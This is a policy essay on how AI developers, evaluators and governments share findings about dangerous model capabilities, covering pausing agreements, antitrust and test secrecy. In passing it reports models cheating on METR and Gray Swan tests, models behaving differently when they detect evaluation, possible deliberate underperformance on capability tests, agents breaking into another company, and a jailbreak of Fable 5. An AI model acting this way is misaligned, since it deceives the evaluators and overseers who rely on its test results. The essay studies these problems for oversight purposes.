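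Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can convey information in rough categories if the speaker and the listener want partly the same thing. The more their interests differ, the fewer categories they can use. Without evidence, a developer with a mild reason to exaggerate might be able to convey that a danger is "serious", but not exactly how serious.

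Critics think Anthropic and OpenAI have strong reasons to exaggerate. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from late September, cites experts, analysts and former government evaluators who thought the two companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and had filed confidentially that summer at valuations of $1 trillion or more, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. David Sacks, the presidential adviser, called their request for an exemption from competition law a pretext for building a cartel.

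An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. This suggests that it did not invent its warnings for the share sale, though it could have had commercial reasons all along. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed out that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, which is a better answer because a pause costs money.

To see why cost matters, suppose a warning brings a developer publicity worth 5 but forces it to delay its model, which costs 8. If the model is harmless, warning leaves the developer 3 worse off than a quiet release, so it doesn't warn. If the model is dangerous, a quiet release would lead to lawsuits costing 6 on average, so the developer warns and loses only 3. Because the developer warns only when the model is dangerous, readers can trust the warning even if the developer cares only about money.

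Real pauses are harder to interpret. OpenAI had to repair its research systems after the Hugging Face break-in anyway, so part of its pause was no sacrifice, and outsiders can't easily tell how much it gave up during the rest.

Companies also have more reason to exaggerate some findings than others. Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview had found flaws in every major operating system was a warning, but it also advertised the product. OpenAI's admission that its agents had broken into another company is easier to believe because it brought OpenAI a subpoena and a Senate inquiry. A company with a motive to exaggerate may still be right. The UK AI Security Institute's tests, for example, suggested that Mythos Preview was skilled at cyberattacks.

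### What can outside testers add?

An evaluator that doesn't profit from a model has less reason to exaggerate, but it may still be unable to give a clear answer. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gave the model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

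METR caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
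| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos by the lowest figure, according to Transformer, but would have been far ahead of both by the highest. A competitor could therefore have concluded from the same test either that it was ahead of Sol or that it was behind.

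How to count cheating depends on what readers want to know. Readers who want a program written without cheating should count it as failure, but those who worry that agents will break out of a test environment may be more interested in the cheating than in the completed tasks.

METR still judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. But it relied partly on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, so its judgment was not wholly independent of the developer.

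METR had also signed a confidentiality agreement that required it to get OpenAI's approval before publishing. METR said the review didn't change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information, and METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. When a developer has this right, a reassuring report is weaker evidence than it looks, because readers might never have seen an alarming one. This is one reason evaluators demanded full editorial control in September, after Anthropic and OpenAI promised them greater access.

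### Models that recognise tests

Even an independent evaluator can get misleading results if a model behaves differently when tested. *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, December 2026) describes this problem. *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (Infobae, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that each generation of models is better at spotting tests, for instance by noticing made-up data. A newer model may therefore recognize a test that an older one did not.

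The evidence came from a study OpenAI had published a month earlier. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar real situations. The test measured whether the models respected warnings they came across while working. Infobae reports that the real situations came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

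All six models did worse in the test, by between 10 and 37 percentage points, although the usual worry is that models behave better when they think someone is testing them. They probably did worse because they often misunderstood what the test was for. Models that correctly guessed its purpose succeeded in 61% of attempts, compared with 23% for models that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions.

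Hsu and Arnesen checked this by changing what they told the models. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Success rates rose substantially when models were told the test's right purpose and fell when they were told a wrong one. The study covered only six models, and the researchers could match test situations with real ones only approximately.

Another developer's model seems to react in the opposite way. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the task was part of a test of agents' behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only fell from 57% to 53%. The study was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

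If recognising a test can make one model look worse and another look better, evaluators need to measure the effect for each model rather than correct every score by the same amount. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticises Anthropic for not doing this with Claude Mythos 5.2. According to the model's system card, awareness of being tested appeared to influence its behaviour in 43% of the audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But the card gives little information about whether this made the behaviour better or worse.

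The same uncertainty affects comparisons between companies. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports results from Gray Swan, a start-up that funds its own public tests and draws its own conclusions. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A gap this large probably reflects a real difference, but part of it could come from how well each model recognises tests. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when someone is testing them.

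Most of this evidence is about how models choose to behave, whereas dangerous-capability findings are about what they can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a test can show that a model has an ability but can't show that it lacks one. A model that fails to complete a simulated attack may have had poor tools, or may have failed on purpose. In one set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of software flaws of a common type. With better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

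Readers generally have better reason to believe a finding that a model is dangerous than one that it is safe, as long as they can see that the model completed the task. They still have to judge whether it would also succeed in the real world.

### Does everyone know where the danger begins?

Even if everyone believes a finding, they may not know whether it is bad enough to require action. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied a similar problem in an experiment about climate tipping points, reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012).

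Participants played in groups of ten, and each could contribute up to 20 chips to a common pool. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Each member of the group received €0.05 for every chip in the pool. If the pool contained too few chips at the end, a "catastrophe" cost every member €15. Before contributing, players could propose a target for the group and pledge an amount, but nobody had to keep a pledge.

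In some groups, everyone knew the group needed exactly 150 chips. An equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6. If the other nine had contributed their shares, a player who gave nothing would save €6 but cause the €15 loss, so it was worth contributing. This made the game a coordination game, and most of these groups avoided the catastrophe.

In other groups, players knew only that the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. Once the pool had reached 100, each extra chip reduced the chance of catastrophe by about one percentage point. An extra chip was worth about €0.20 to the player who bought it (€0.15 from the lower risk plus the usual €0.05) and €2 to the whole group, but it could cost €1. Everyone would have been better off if all ten had contributed everything, yet each did better by leaving the expensive chips to others. This made the game a prisoner's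 dilemma, and cooperation collapsed.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss had no such effect. Groups that knew the threshold still cooperated when they knew only that a catastrophe would cost between €10 and €20. In a follow-up experiment, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups could often cooperate when the range of possible thresholds was narrow, but not when it was wide.

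If AI developers respond as the players did, they need a fairly precise idea of the capability at which serious danger begins, but they don't need to agree on how much damage a dangerous model could do. The comparison is imperfect. The players had equal resources and no competitors to overtake, and each could help by contributing a little more, whereas a developer that continues alone might create the danger by itself.

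Developers could agree on a limit even if nobody knows where the danger begins, and a precise limit would make violations obvious. But in the experiment, fear of catastrophe gave participants a reason to contribute, because they all knew that falling one chip short would cause it. Slightly exceeding a limit that developers chose themselves may cause no harm, so the agreement also needs penalties or a fear of losing the others' cooperation.

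### Would a competitor understand "Critical" in the same way?

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. Two days later the company began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. It planned to give only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber capabilities.

Birch, one of the hypothetical developers from earlier, would learn from this that OpenAI considers Astra very dangerous, but would be less sure what to do about its own model. If Birch had read only OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which requires a halt at this level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, it might take "Critical" as a signal to stop. It might instead restrict access and carry on if it had watched what OpenAI did in September. Both readings could be correct if OpenAI had specified its safeguards in time.

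Companies use the word "critical" differently. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) classifies a model as critical only if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario. A model might therefore stop being critical once a competitor's model could do the same things. OpenAI's definition depends on what a model can do, whether or not other models can do it too.

Companies can also disagree about how much evidence the label requires. On 7 August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and it applied the label 25 days later. A company that acts when it can't rule out a danger will stop much earlier than one that waits for proof.

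A shared test would be easier to interpret than a shared term. Birch and Cedar could agree to act if a model completes a certain attack on a well-defended network in at least 30% of attempts, with fixed tools and a fixed computing budget. They would also need to give each model enough attempts. If both have a model whose true success rate is 40%, and each model gets ten attempts, there is a 28% chance that only one reaches the threshold, purely by luck. With 100 attempts each, that chance is about 3%.

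Publishing every detail of a test for dangerous capabilities could help attackers and let developers train their models to do well or badly on it. An outside evaluator could instead keep the tasks secret, run them on each company's model, and publish only the rules and the results.

### Agreeing in advance to pause

Even with a clear threshold, Birch may hesitate to pause if it doesn't know what Cedar will do. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, propose that the developers of the most capable models settle this beforehand. Their scheme has five steps:

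1. Developers or outside evaluators test these models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and doesn't release it. The developer also pauses work on similar models, restricts access to any already in use, and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and take the same measures with their own similar models.
4. The developer secures the model, investigates why it failed, and adds safeguards, perhaps with outside help.
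5. Developers resume work only when they reach a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that caused the pause.

The developer that finds the danger can tell the others directly, publish the finding, or tell a third party that passes it on. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which mainly differ in who does this and who makes sure that everyone pauses:

| Version | How other developers learn of the danger | Who checks that they pause | Who decides when to resume |
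|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | From published results | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | From the developer | The other developers, backed by contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | From an auditor that tests everyone's models | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | From a regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

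Only voluntary pausing depends on publication. The public has to know about the danger because, in this version, only public pressure makes developers stop. Alaga and Schuett like this version least because they think money, prestige or national interest could outweigh public pressure, and developers might choose tests their models would pass.

Contractual penalties could turn the prisoner's dilemma described earlier into a coordination game, provided they cost a company more than it would gain by continuing alone. But nobody knows how large that gain is, and a company that expects a decisive lead might pay the penalty and continue.

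Alaga and Schuett consider a mutual auditor especially promising, because it would apply the same tests to every company and could see some of what each was doing during a pause. But developers may not trust one organisation with so much power over their business. If there were several auditors, a company that had fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up.

Alaga and Schuett's scheme also doesn't set the danger threshold or define which models count as "similar". If Birch's model fails a test, Cedar could argue that its own model works differently and continue training it. Developers would have to settle this before anyone had a commercial interest in the answer.

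### Would a joint pause be legal?

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide from October 2026, warns that an agreement to slow AI development could look like an agreement to restrict output or innovation. A law on joint research gives only partial protection.

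AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports on a case from 21 September, nine days after the companies' leaders publicly supported a slower pace. The plaintiffs allege that the companies coordinated a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers. Public statements can reassure competitors that they won't be pausing alone, but may also help a plaintiff argue that the competitors made an agreement.

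Lawyers disagree about how antitrust law applies. Clubic reports that John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thought the companies had made trouble for themselves by talking about slowing down. In his view, they could instead have worked on joint safety procedures and treated slower releases as a consequence. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition.

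AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The title echoes Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, who suspected that regulation combined with an exemption would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, but they also suggest ways to organise safety talks.

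The companies don't fully agree about what they need. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that Anthropic proposed a limited government waiver. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said the companies could work together on safety without one. Both may be right, because sharing information about a danger carries much less legal risk than agreeing when to release a model.

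Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* distinguishes sharing technical information from coordinating development. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break competition law. Developers could use that statement as a model for sharing findings about dangerous capabilities. But it doesn't settle whether they may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases, as a joint pause requires.

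Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any leading AI developer with a concern, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. Companies can also ask the department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Lent and Schwartz (2026) report in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* that the department relaunched this service in July 2026 but in August withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987. A favourable letter would therefore give a company some reassurance, but the department could later withdraw it.

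In mid-November, it was still an open question whether coordinated slowdowns needed special protection, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put that question to its contributors. Developers that operate in Europe must also consider European law. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner exhaust systems and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI developers could run a similar risk if a safety agreement also limited how safe each company made its models.

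A mutual auditor might avoid part of the antitrust problem, because each developer would sign its own contract with the auditor and none would have to discuss its plans with a competitor. Alaga and Schuett suggest that a third party could reduce the legal concerns, but they are not competition lawyers and don't claim to have settled the matter. A court could still ask whether the separate contracts amounted to one agreement. A legal requirement would be safer for the companies, since they would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other.

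### Has anyone tried it?

There is no public sign that developers have tried the whole scheme. OpenAI representatives told reporters in September that they had talked to Anthropic, Google and others about pausing development, according to ABC News, but no joint pause followed.

Voluntary pausing came closest to being tried in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic stopped its cyber tests. But Anthropic stopped because of what it found about its own models, whereas under the scheme OpenAI's finding would have been enough reason for Anthropic to stop.

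Some of what a mutual auditor would need also exists. Irregular and METR have each tested models from competing companies. Neither appears to have a contract that requires one developer to pause when another's model fails a test, and no American law requires this.

Developers could start with a trial that doesn't commit them to pausing. An auditor would run the same test on each developer's model and notify every developer if any model crossed an agreed threshold. Each developer would decide for itself how to respond and publish its decision within a week. The trial would show whether developers interpret the threshold the same way, and it would probably raise fewer legal problems than an agreement to pause.

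## Can confidential sharing do the same job?

Alder can make its finding common knowledge between Birch and Cedar without publishing it, by presenting it to both companies in the same room. If Alder phoned them separately, each might be unsure what the other knows.

Confidential sharing breaks down when the outcome also depends on a company that wasn't included. Suppose a fourth developer, Elm, is as advanced as the others but wasn't invited. Pausing is worth 4 to each company if all four pause and 0 if any of them continues, while continuing is worth 2. The others see a 30% chance that Elm will discover the danger by itself and stop. Even if Birch is certain that Alder and Cedar will pause, pausing is worth only 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 to Birch, less than the 2 it gets from continuing. Birch therefore continues despite understanding the danger, and Alder and Cedar do the same.

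They can safely leave Elm out if it is far behind, though perhaps not for long. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the cyber skills of open models, which anyone can download, with those of the leading closed models. It found that recent open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. A pact among the leading companies might therefore be enough for only a few months.

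Outsiders can't check on the group either. If Birch privately promises to add safeguards and then doesn't, customers and legislators won't know it made the promise.

Secrets also become harder to keep as more people hear them. If each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking in any month, a secret shared with three recipients has about a 30% chance of leaking within six months, and one shared with ten has about a 70% chance. The Treasury's private meeting with bank chiefs about Mythos Preview stayed secret for two days.

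### What would each channel pass on?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, has proposed rules for one kind of finding. Its *Issue Brief* on tests of biological capabilities sorts information into three tiers:

- **Public:** the research question, the general method, the models tested, the main findings (such as an overall risk level) and the study's limitations.
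- **Trusted networks:** detailed threat scenarios, methods and interpretation. Recipients can include government agencies, researchers and other developers.
- **Private:** specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private datasets. Only people responsible for dealing with the risk, such as the developer and sometimes a government agency, receive these.

The tier can depend on the result. If a test shows that a model has crossed a capability threshold, the developer may publish the overall risk level and keep most of the rest private. Some experts consulted by the Forum wanted more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check that the developer looked hard enough. Many also wanted developers to publish techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, but there wasn't enough agreement to put these in the public tier.

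The tiers limit how far information may travel, but they don't require that any particular member receive it. If Alder sends a detailed result to its "trusted network", Birch may get it without knowing whether Cedar did. The members could fix this by agreeing to send every middle-tier report to all of them at once.

In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Competition law restricts this kind of sharing less than it restricts agreements about release dates. But the tiers are only preliminary recommendations. No public account appears to describe a member sharing a dangerous-capability finding with the others under the agreement, though outsiders may never hear of such sharing even if the channel works well.

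A clearinghouse would be responsible for deciding who needs to know. In a 2024 design modelled on how security researchers report software flaws, developers and independent researchers report dangerous capabilities to a US government office. The office weeds out minor reports and passes the rest to working groups of "defenders", agencies and companies able to do something about the danger. For example, a developer might find before release that its model can break into a certain kind of industrial system. The office would bring in the agencies responsible for that industry, and the developer would help them use the model to find and fix weaknesses. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the public, and therefore attackers, find out.

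Confidential sharing only works if people agree on what counts as a dangerous capability. If the definition is vague, cautious companies may send the coordinator too many trivial reports, while others may decide that their finding doesn't qualify. The coordinator would also have to tell defenders who else had received a report. Otherwise, its reports would raise the same doubts as Alder's separate phone calls.

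The United States has not set up this clearinghouse. The design built on a reporting requirement in an executive order that President Biden issued and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

National AI institutes could also tell each other what they find. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* sorts information by how much damage a leak would do. Under its proposal, the British and American institutes would freely share testing standards and definitions of an AI incident with an international network of institutes. They would decide case by case whether to share test results for models already on the market. They would keep results for unreleased models out of the network, though they might share them with a close ally. This would protect companies' secrets, but most governments would hear about a danger only after the model was on the market.

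Britain and the United States have a memorandum on sharing research and model testing. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the British institute appears to have been better at this work. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's report on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 both list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that its American counterpart found.

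| Channel | What it passes on | Who receives it | Has anyone used it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Detailed methods and results; threats and worrying capabilities | Other developers, agencies, selected researchers | Unclear from public sources |
| Government clearinghouse | Reports of dangerous capabilities | Agencies and companies that can respond | No |
| National AI institutes | Standards, and some test results | Other institutes, mainly close allies | Yes, to some extent |

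### How did a private report take Fable 5 off the market?

In June 2026, officials received a confidential finding and acted on it within about a day. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model for general use, on 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand and that the government did not object. Two days after the release, Amazon reportedly called administration officials to share a report on how it had jailbroken the model (got past its safeguards) and reached abilities that it considered a threat to national security.

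At 5:21 the next afternoon, Anthropic received an order forbidding it to let any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*. The order also applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

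Anthropic said the order cited national security but gave no specific details. The company had to work out what the problem was, and believed it was a narrow jailbreak of Fable 5. It argued that Amazon's demonstration had found only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims* adds that the company also maintained its safeguards had stopped the researchers from producing working attack code. Fortune (2026) reports that the administration feared hostile users could get past the safeguards.

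According to Transformer, the Commerce Department's testing centre appears to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and its evaluations seem to have had little influence on what happened.

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In a letter described by DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He said the department could reimpose the restrictions.

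The Fable case shows how fast confidential sharing can work when the recipient has the power to give orders. The officials didn't need Anthropic to believe the finding or trust that its competitors would also hold back. Asking several developers to hold back voluntarily would probably have taken much longer.

But almost nobody could check whether the order made sense. If Anthropic was right that other public models could find the same flaws, the order took away a tool that defenders were using and left attackers with several alternatives. If Amazon was right, officials stopped a serious threat three days after the model went on sale. Publishing the finding would have let independent researchers run the same test on other companies' models.

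Publishing the jailbreak itself would have been reckless while Fable 5 was on sale, because anyone could have tried it. Under the Forum's tiers, such a weakness would stay private until the developer had fixed it, or for a set time such as twelve months. Keeping the details from the public doesn't justify keeping them from the developer, which has to fix the problem. Officials could have given Anthropic the full report in confidence and told the public only that testers had got past the safeguards.

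Private reports are also open to abuse. A company that sells AI models could exaggerate a rival's weakness to officials, knowing that neither the rival nor the public would see its evidence. There is no evidence that Amazon did this, and it had money to lose as a major investor in Anthropic. The risk would be smaller if the accused developer always had the right to see the evidence and respond to it.

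### What did the United States stop publishing?

The government was already moving towards secrecy when Amazon called. Early in June, Trump signed an executive order asking developers to volunteer their most advanced models for federal testing up to 30 days before release.

The main federal body for this work was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, which tested models before release and published its assessments. The following week, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told it to stop publishing while they put the order into effect, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. CAISI kept testing models for the government's own use.

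By the beginning of August, officials had finished the framework for testing models under the order but kept it confidential, so outsiders didn't know what standards a model had to meet. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* points out that neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or say which companies had taken part. Sam Altman chose to say that OpenAI had submitted Astra, and called the process "productive".

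Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued to see the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages, which Marcus (2026) wrote revealed the framework only "very partly" (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides also reached an agreement that month, but at the end of October the cyber director's office declined to produce key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). The office withheld all 30 records in question, citing national security among its reasons (Reed, 2026, *White House withholds AI testing framework records*).

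By November, the testing centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and was still not publishing. It had no permanent head, and officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

Cairncross lost his job later that month. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports that his successor is Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer. There is no sign yet that she will release the framework. Each company that signed the White House accord aims to have a board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review its compliance, but none of the accord's deadlines reported by CNA requires anyone to publish a test result.

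### What does Britain still publish?

On 1 December, AISI published results for three OpenAI models that it had told to take control of part of Zero Energy, a simulated company network it built with much stronger defences than its earlier ones. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

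This partly answers the objection that AISI's earlier results came from weakly defended networks. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human security team was watching the network. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI published these limitations alongside the results.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published advice on the same day. It warned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it urged all organisations to review their risk assessments, because it said any from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date, and to disconnect any system that didn't need to be online. Organisations could have followed this advice without the test results, but the results gave them a reason to do it sooner.

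The British government also shared findings privately before publishing them. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that the Prime Minister received the findings before he called on Monday for a clear limit to keep AI under human control. The public saw them on Tuesday. A government can therefore brief the people who need to prepare a response and still publish soon afterwards.

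OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards. Readers could compare that reply with AISI's description of the test. If the results had stayed inside the government, customers would have seen neither the reply nor the description.

But AISI can publish results only for models that companies give it to test. Anthropic gave no organisation outside the United States early access to Mythos 5.1, which it released on 1 September. It was the first Anthropic model to go on sale without testing by AISI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share three other new models with AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior US official said this was the policy for every new frontier model because the developers were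 American.

The administration dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The dispute lasted only a few weeks, but it showed that even close allies may keep unreleased models from each other.

AISI also has far more money than its American counterpart. The Associated Press puts the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Transformer's earlier comparison put AISI's funding at almost six times the American centre's. In October, the British government promised AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. It would therefore be unfair to blame secrecy alone for the American centre's failures.

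### Is the secrecy worth it?

Governments have good reasons to keep some findings secret. Attackers can learn what to try from a detailed result, and a foreign government may learn which weaknesses worry American officials most. Security agencies can also combine a test result with intelligence they could never publish. If officials had to make every assessment public, they might leave out the most useful parts.

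Where testing is voluntary, developers that fear embarrassment might also refuse to take part. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* warns that an institute could lose developers' trust, and with it their information, by sharing too widely. The British experience suggests that this risk is manageable. Developers have continued to give their models to AISI even though it publishes results. AISI did lose some access in September, but at least some of that loss was due to the White House's reported request rather than fear of publication.

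Associated Press reports that some people also see an advantage in bringing the American centre closer to the president, because this could make it more prominent and perhaps better funded. A secret assessment might achieve more than a published one if the president reads only the secret one.

The critics quoted by the Associated Press worry that officials could alter or soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argues that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy, which draws attention away from risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. He wants officials to explain their decisions publicly. Without the test results, outsiders can't tell whether the government approved a model because it was safe or because its developer had political connections.

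Some information about a test can be published while the rest stays confidential, though this debate often treats it all as one secret. A government could, for example, publish the rules and the list of participants but withhold the methods and detailed results. The rules and the list can matter a great deal for joint action.

The agency described earlier sent messages to Birch and Cedar, each with a 90% chance of arriving. Both companies could pause because each knew that the agency always wrote to both. But suppose the agency writes only to companies that take part in voluntary testing, and won't say who they are. If Birch thinks there is only a 50% chance that Cedar takes part, it puts the chance that Cedar got a message at 45%. Pausing is then worth 1.8 to Birch, less than the 2 from continuing, so Birch continues. The agency could restore Birch's confidence by publishing a list of participants,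 without revealing any test results.

By this reasoning, the American framework should be public, because it would help companies predict each other's behaviour and would probably help attackers less than a description of a successful attack would. Officials could reply that publishing the exact standards would let companies train their models to pass. Even then, officials could publish the general criteria and the names of the companies.

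Delayed publication is another compromise, but the right delay depends on what is being disclosed. Twelve months is reasonable for a particular jailbreak, which the developer can fix in the meantime, but would often be too long for a general capability. If open models catch up in four to seven months, attackers could have the same capability for at least five months before the public was warned.

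The harm the American halt has done so far is hard to measure. American hospitals and banks can still get information from AISI's reports and the developers' system cards. Researchers could ask network managers which evaluations they had read and what they had changed as a result. If most managers relied on British reports, the halt might have done little damage, but the United States would be depending on another government to inform its own companies.

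### What does the law make public?

Several laws divide information between the public and officials so that neither companies nor the current government can decide everything. The table covers the main rules in California, New York and the European Union for developers of the most advanced models.

| Law | What the public can read | What goes only to officials |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Large developers' safety frameworks; for each new model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators | Summaries of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company, normally every three months; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
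| New York's RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | Large developers' safety frameworks | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | A list of the models that the European Commission classes as posing systemic risk; a summary of each model's training content | Reports of serious incidents; technical documents on request |
| EU Code of Practice (a voluntary way to comply with the Act) | Summaries of safety frameworks and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Full safety frameworks and model reports |

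These rules generally require developers to make their plans public and to report what went wrong to officials. Under SB 53, developers must publish the risk summary for a new model by the time they release the model. They can remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

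Under SB 53, the public may not learn about a dangerous capability in an unreleased model. Astra was still unreleased when OpenAI issued its warning in August. SB 53 would have let the company limit what it disclosed about Astra's internal use to a confidential summary for California's Office of Emergency Services.

Incident reports are confidential too. SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an annual summary that doesn't identify the developers. Officials may forward a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. The law doesn't set up a way to share reports with other developers, so if Birch reported an incident to California, Cedar might not hear about it until the annual summary.

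SB 53's definition of an incident also leaves gaps. It mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. It includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so lawyers could argue about whether the company had to report it.

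Congress may change this division. The FRONTIER Act, introduced by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would stop states from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in November Trahan proposed letting states keep any rules that give more protection than the bill.

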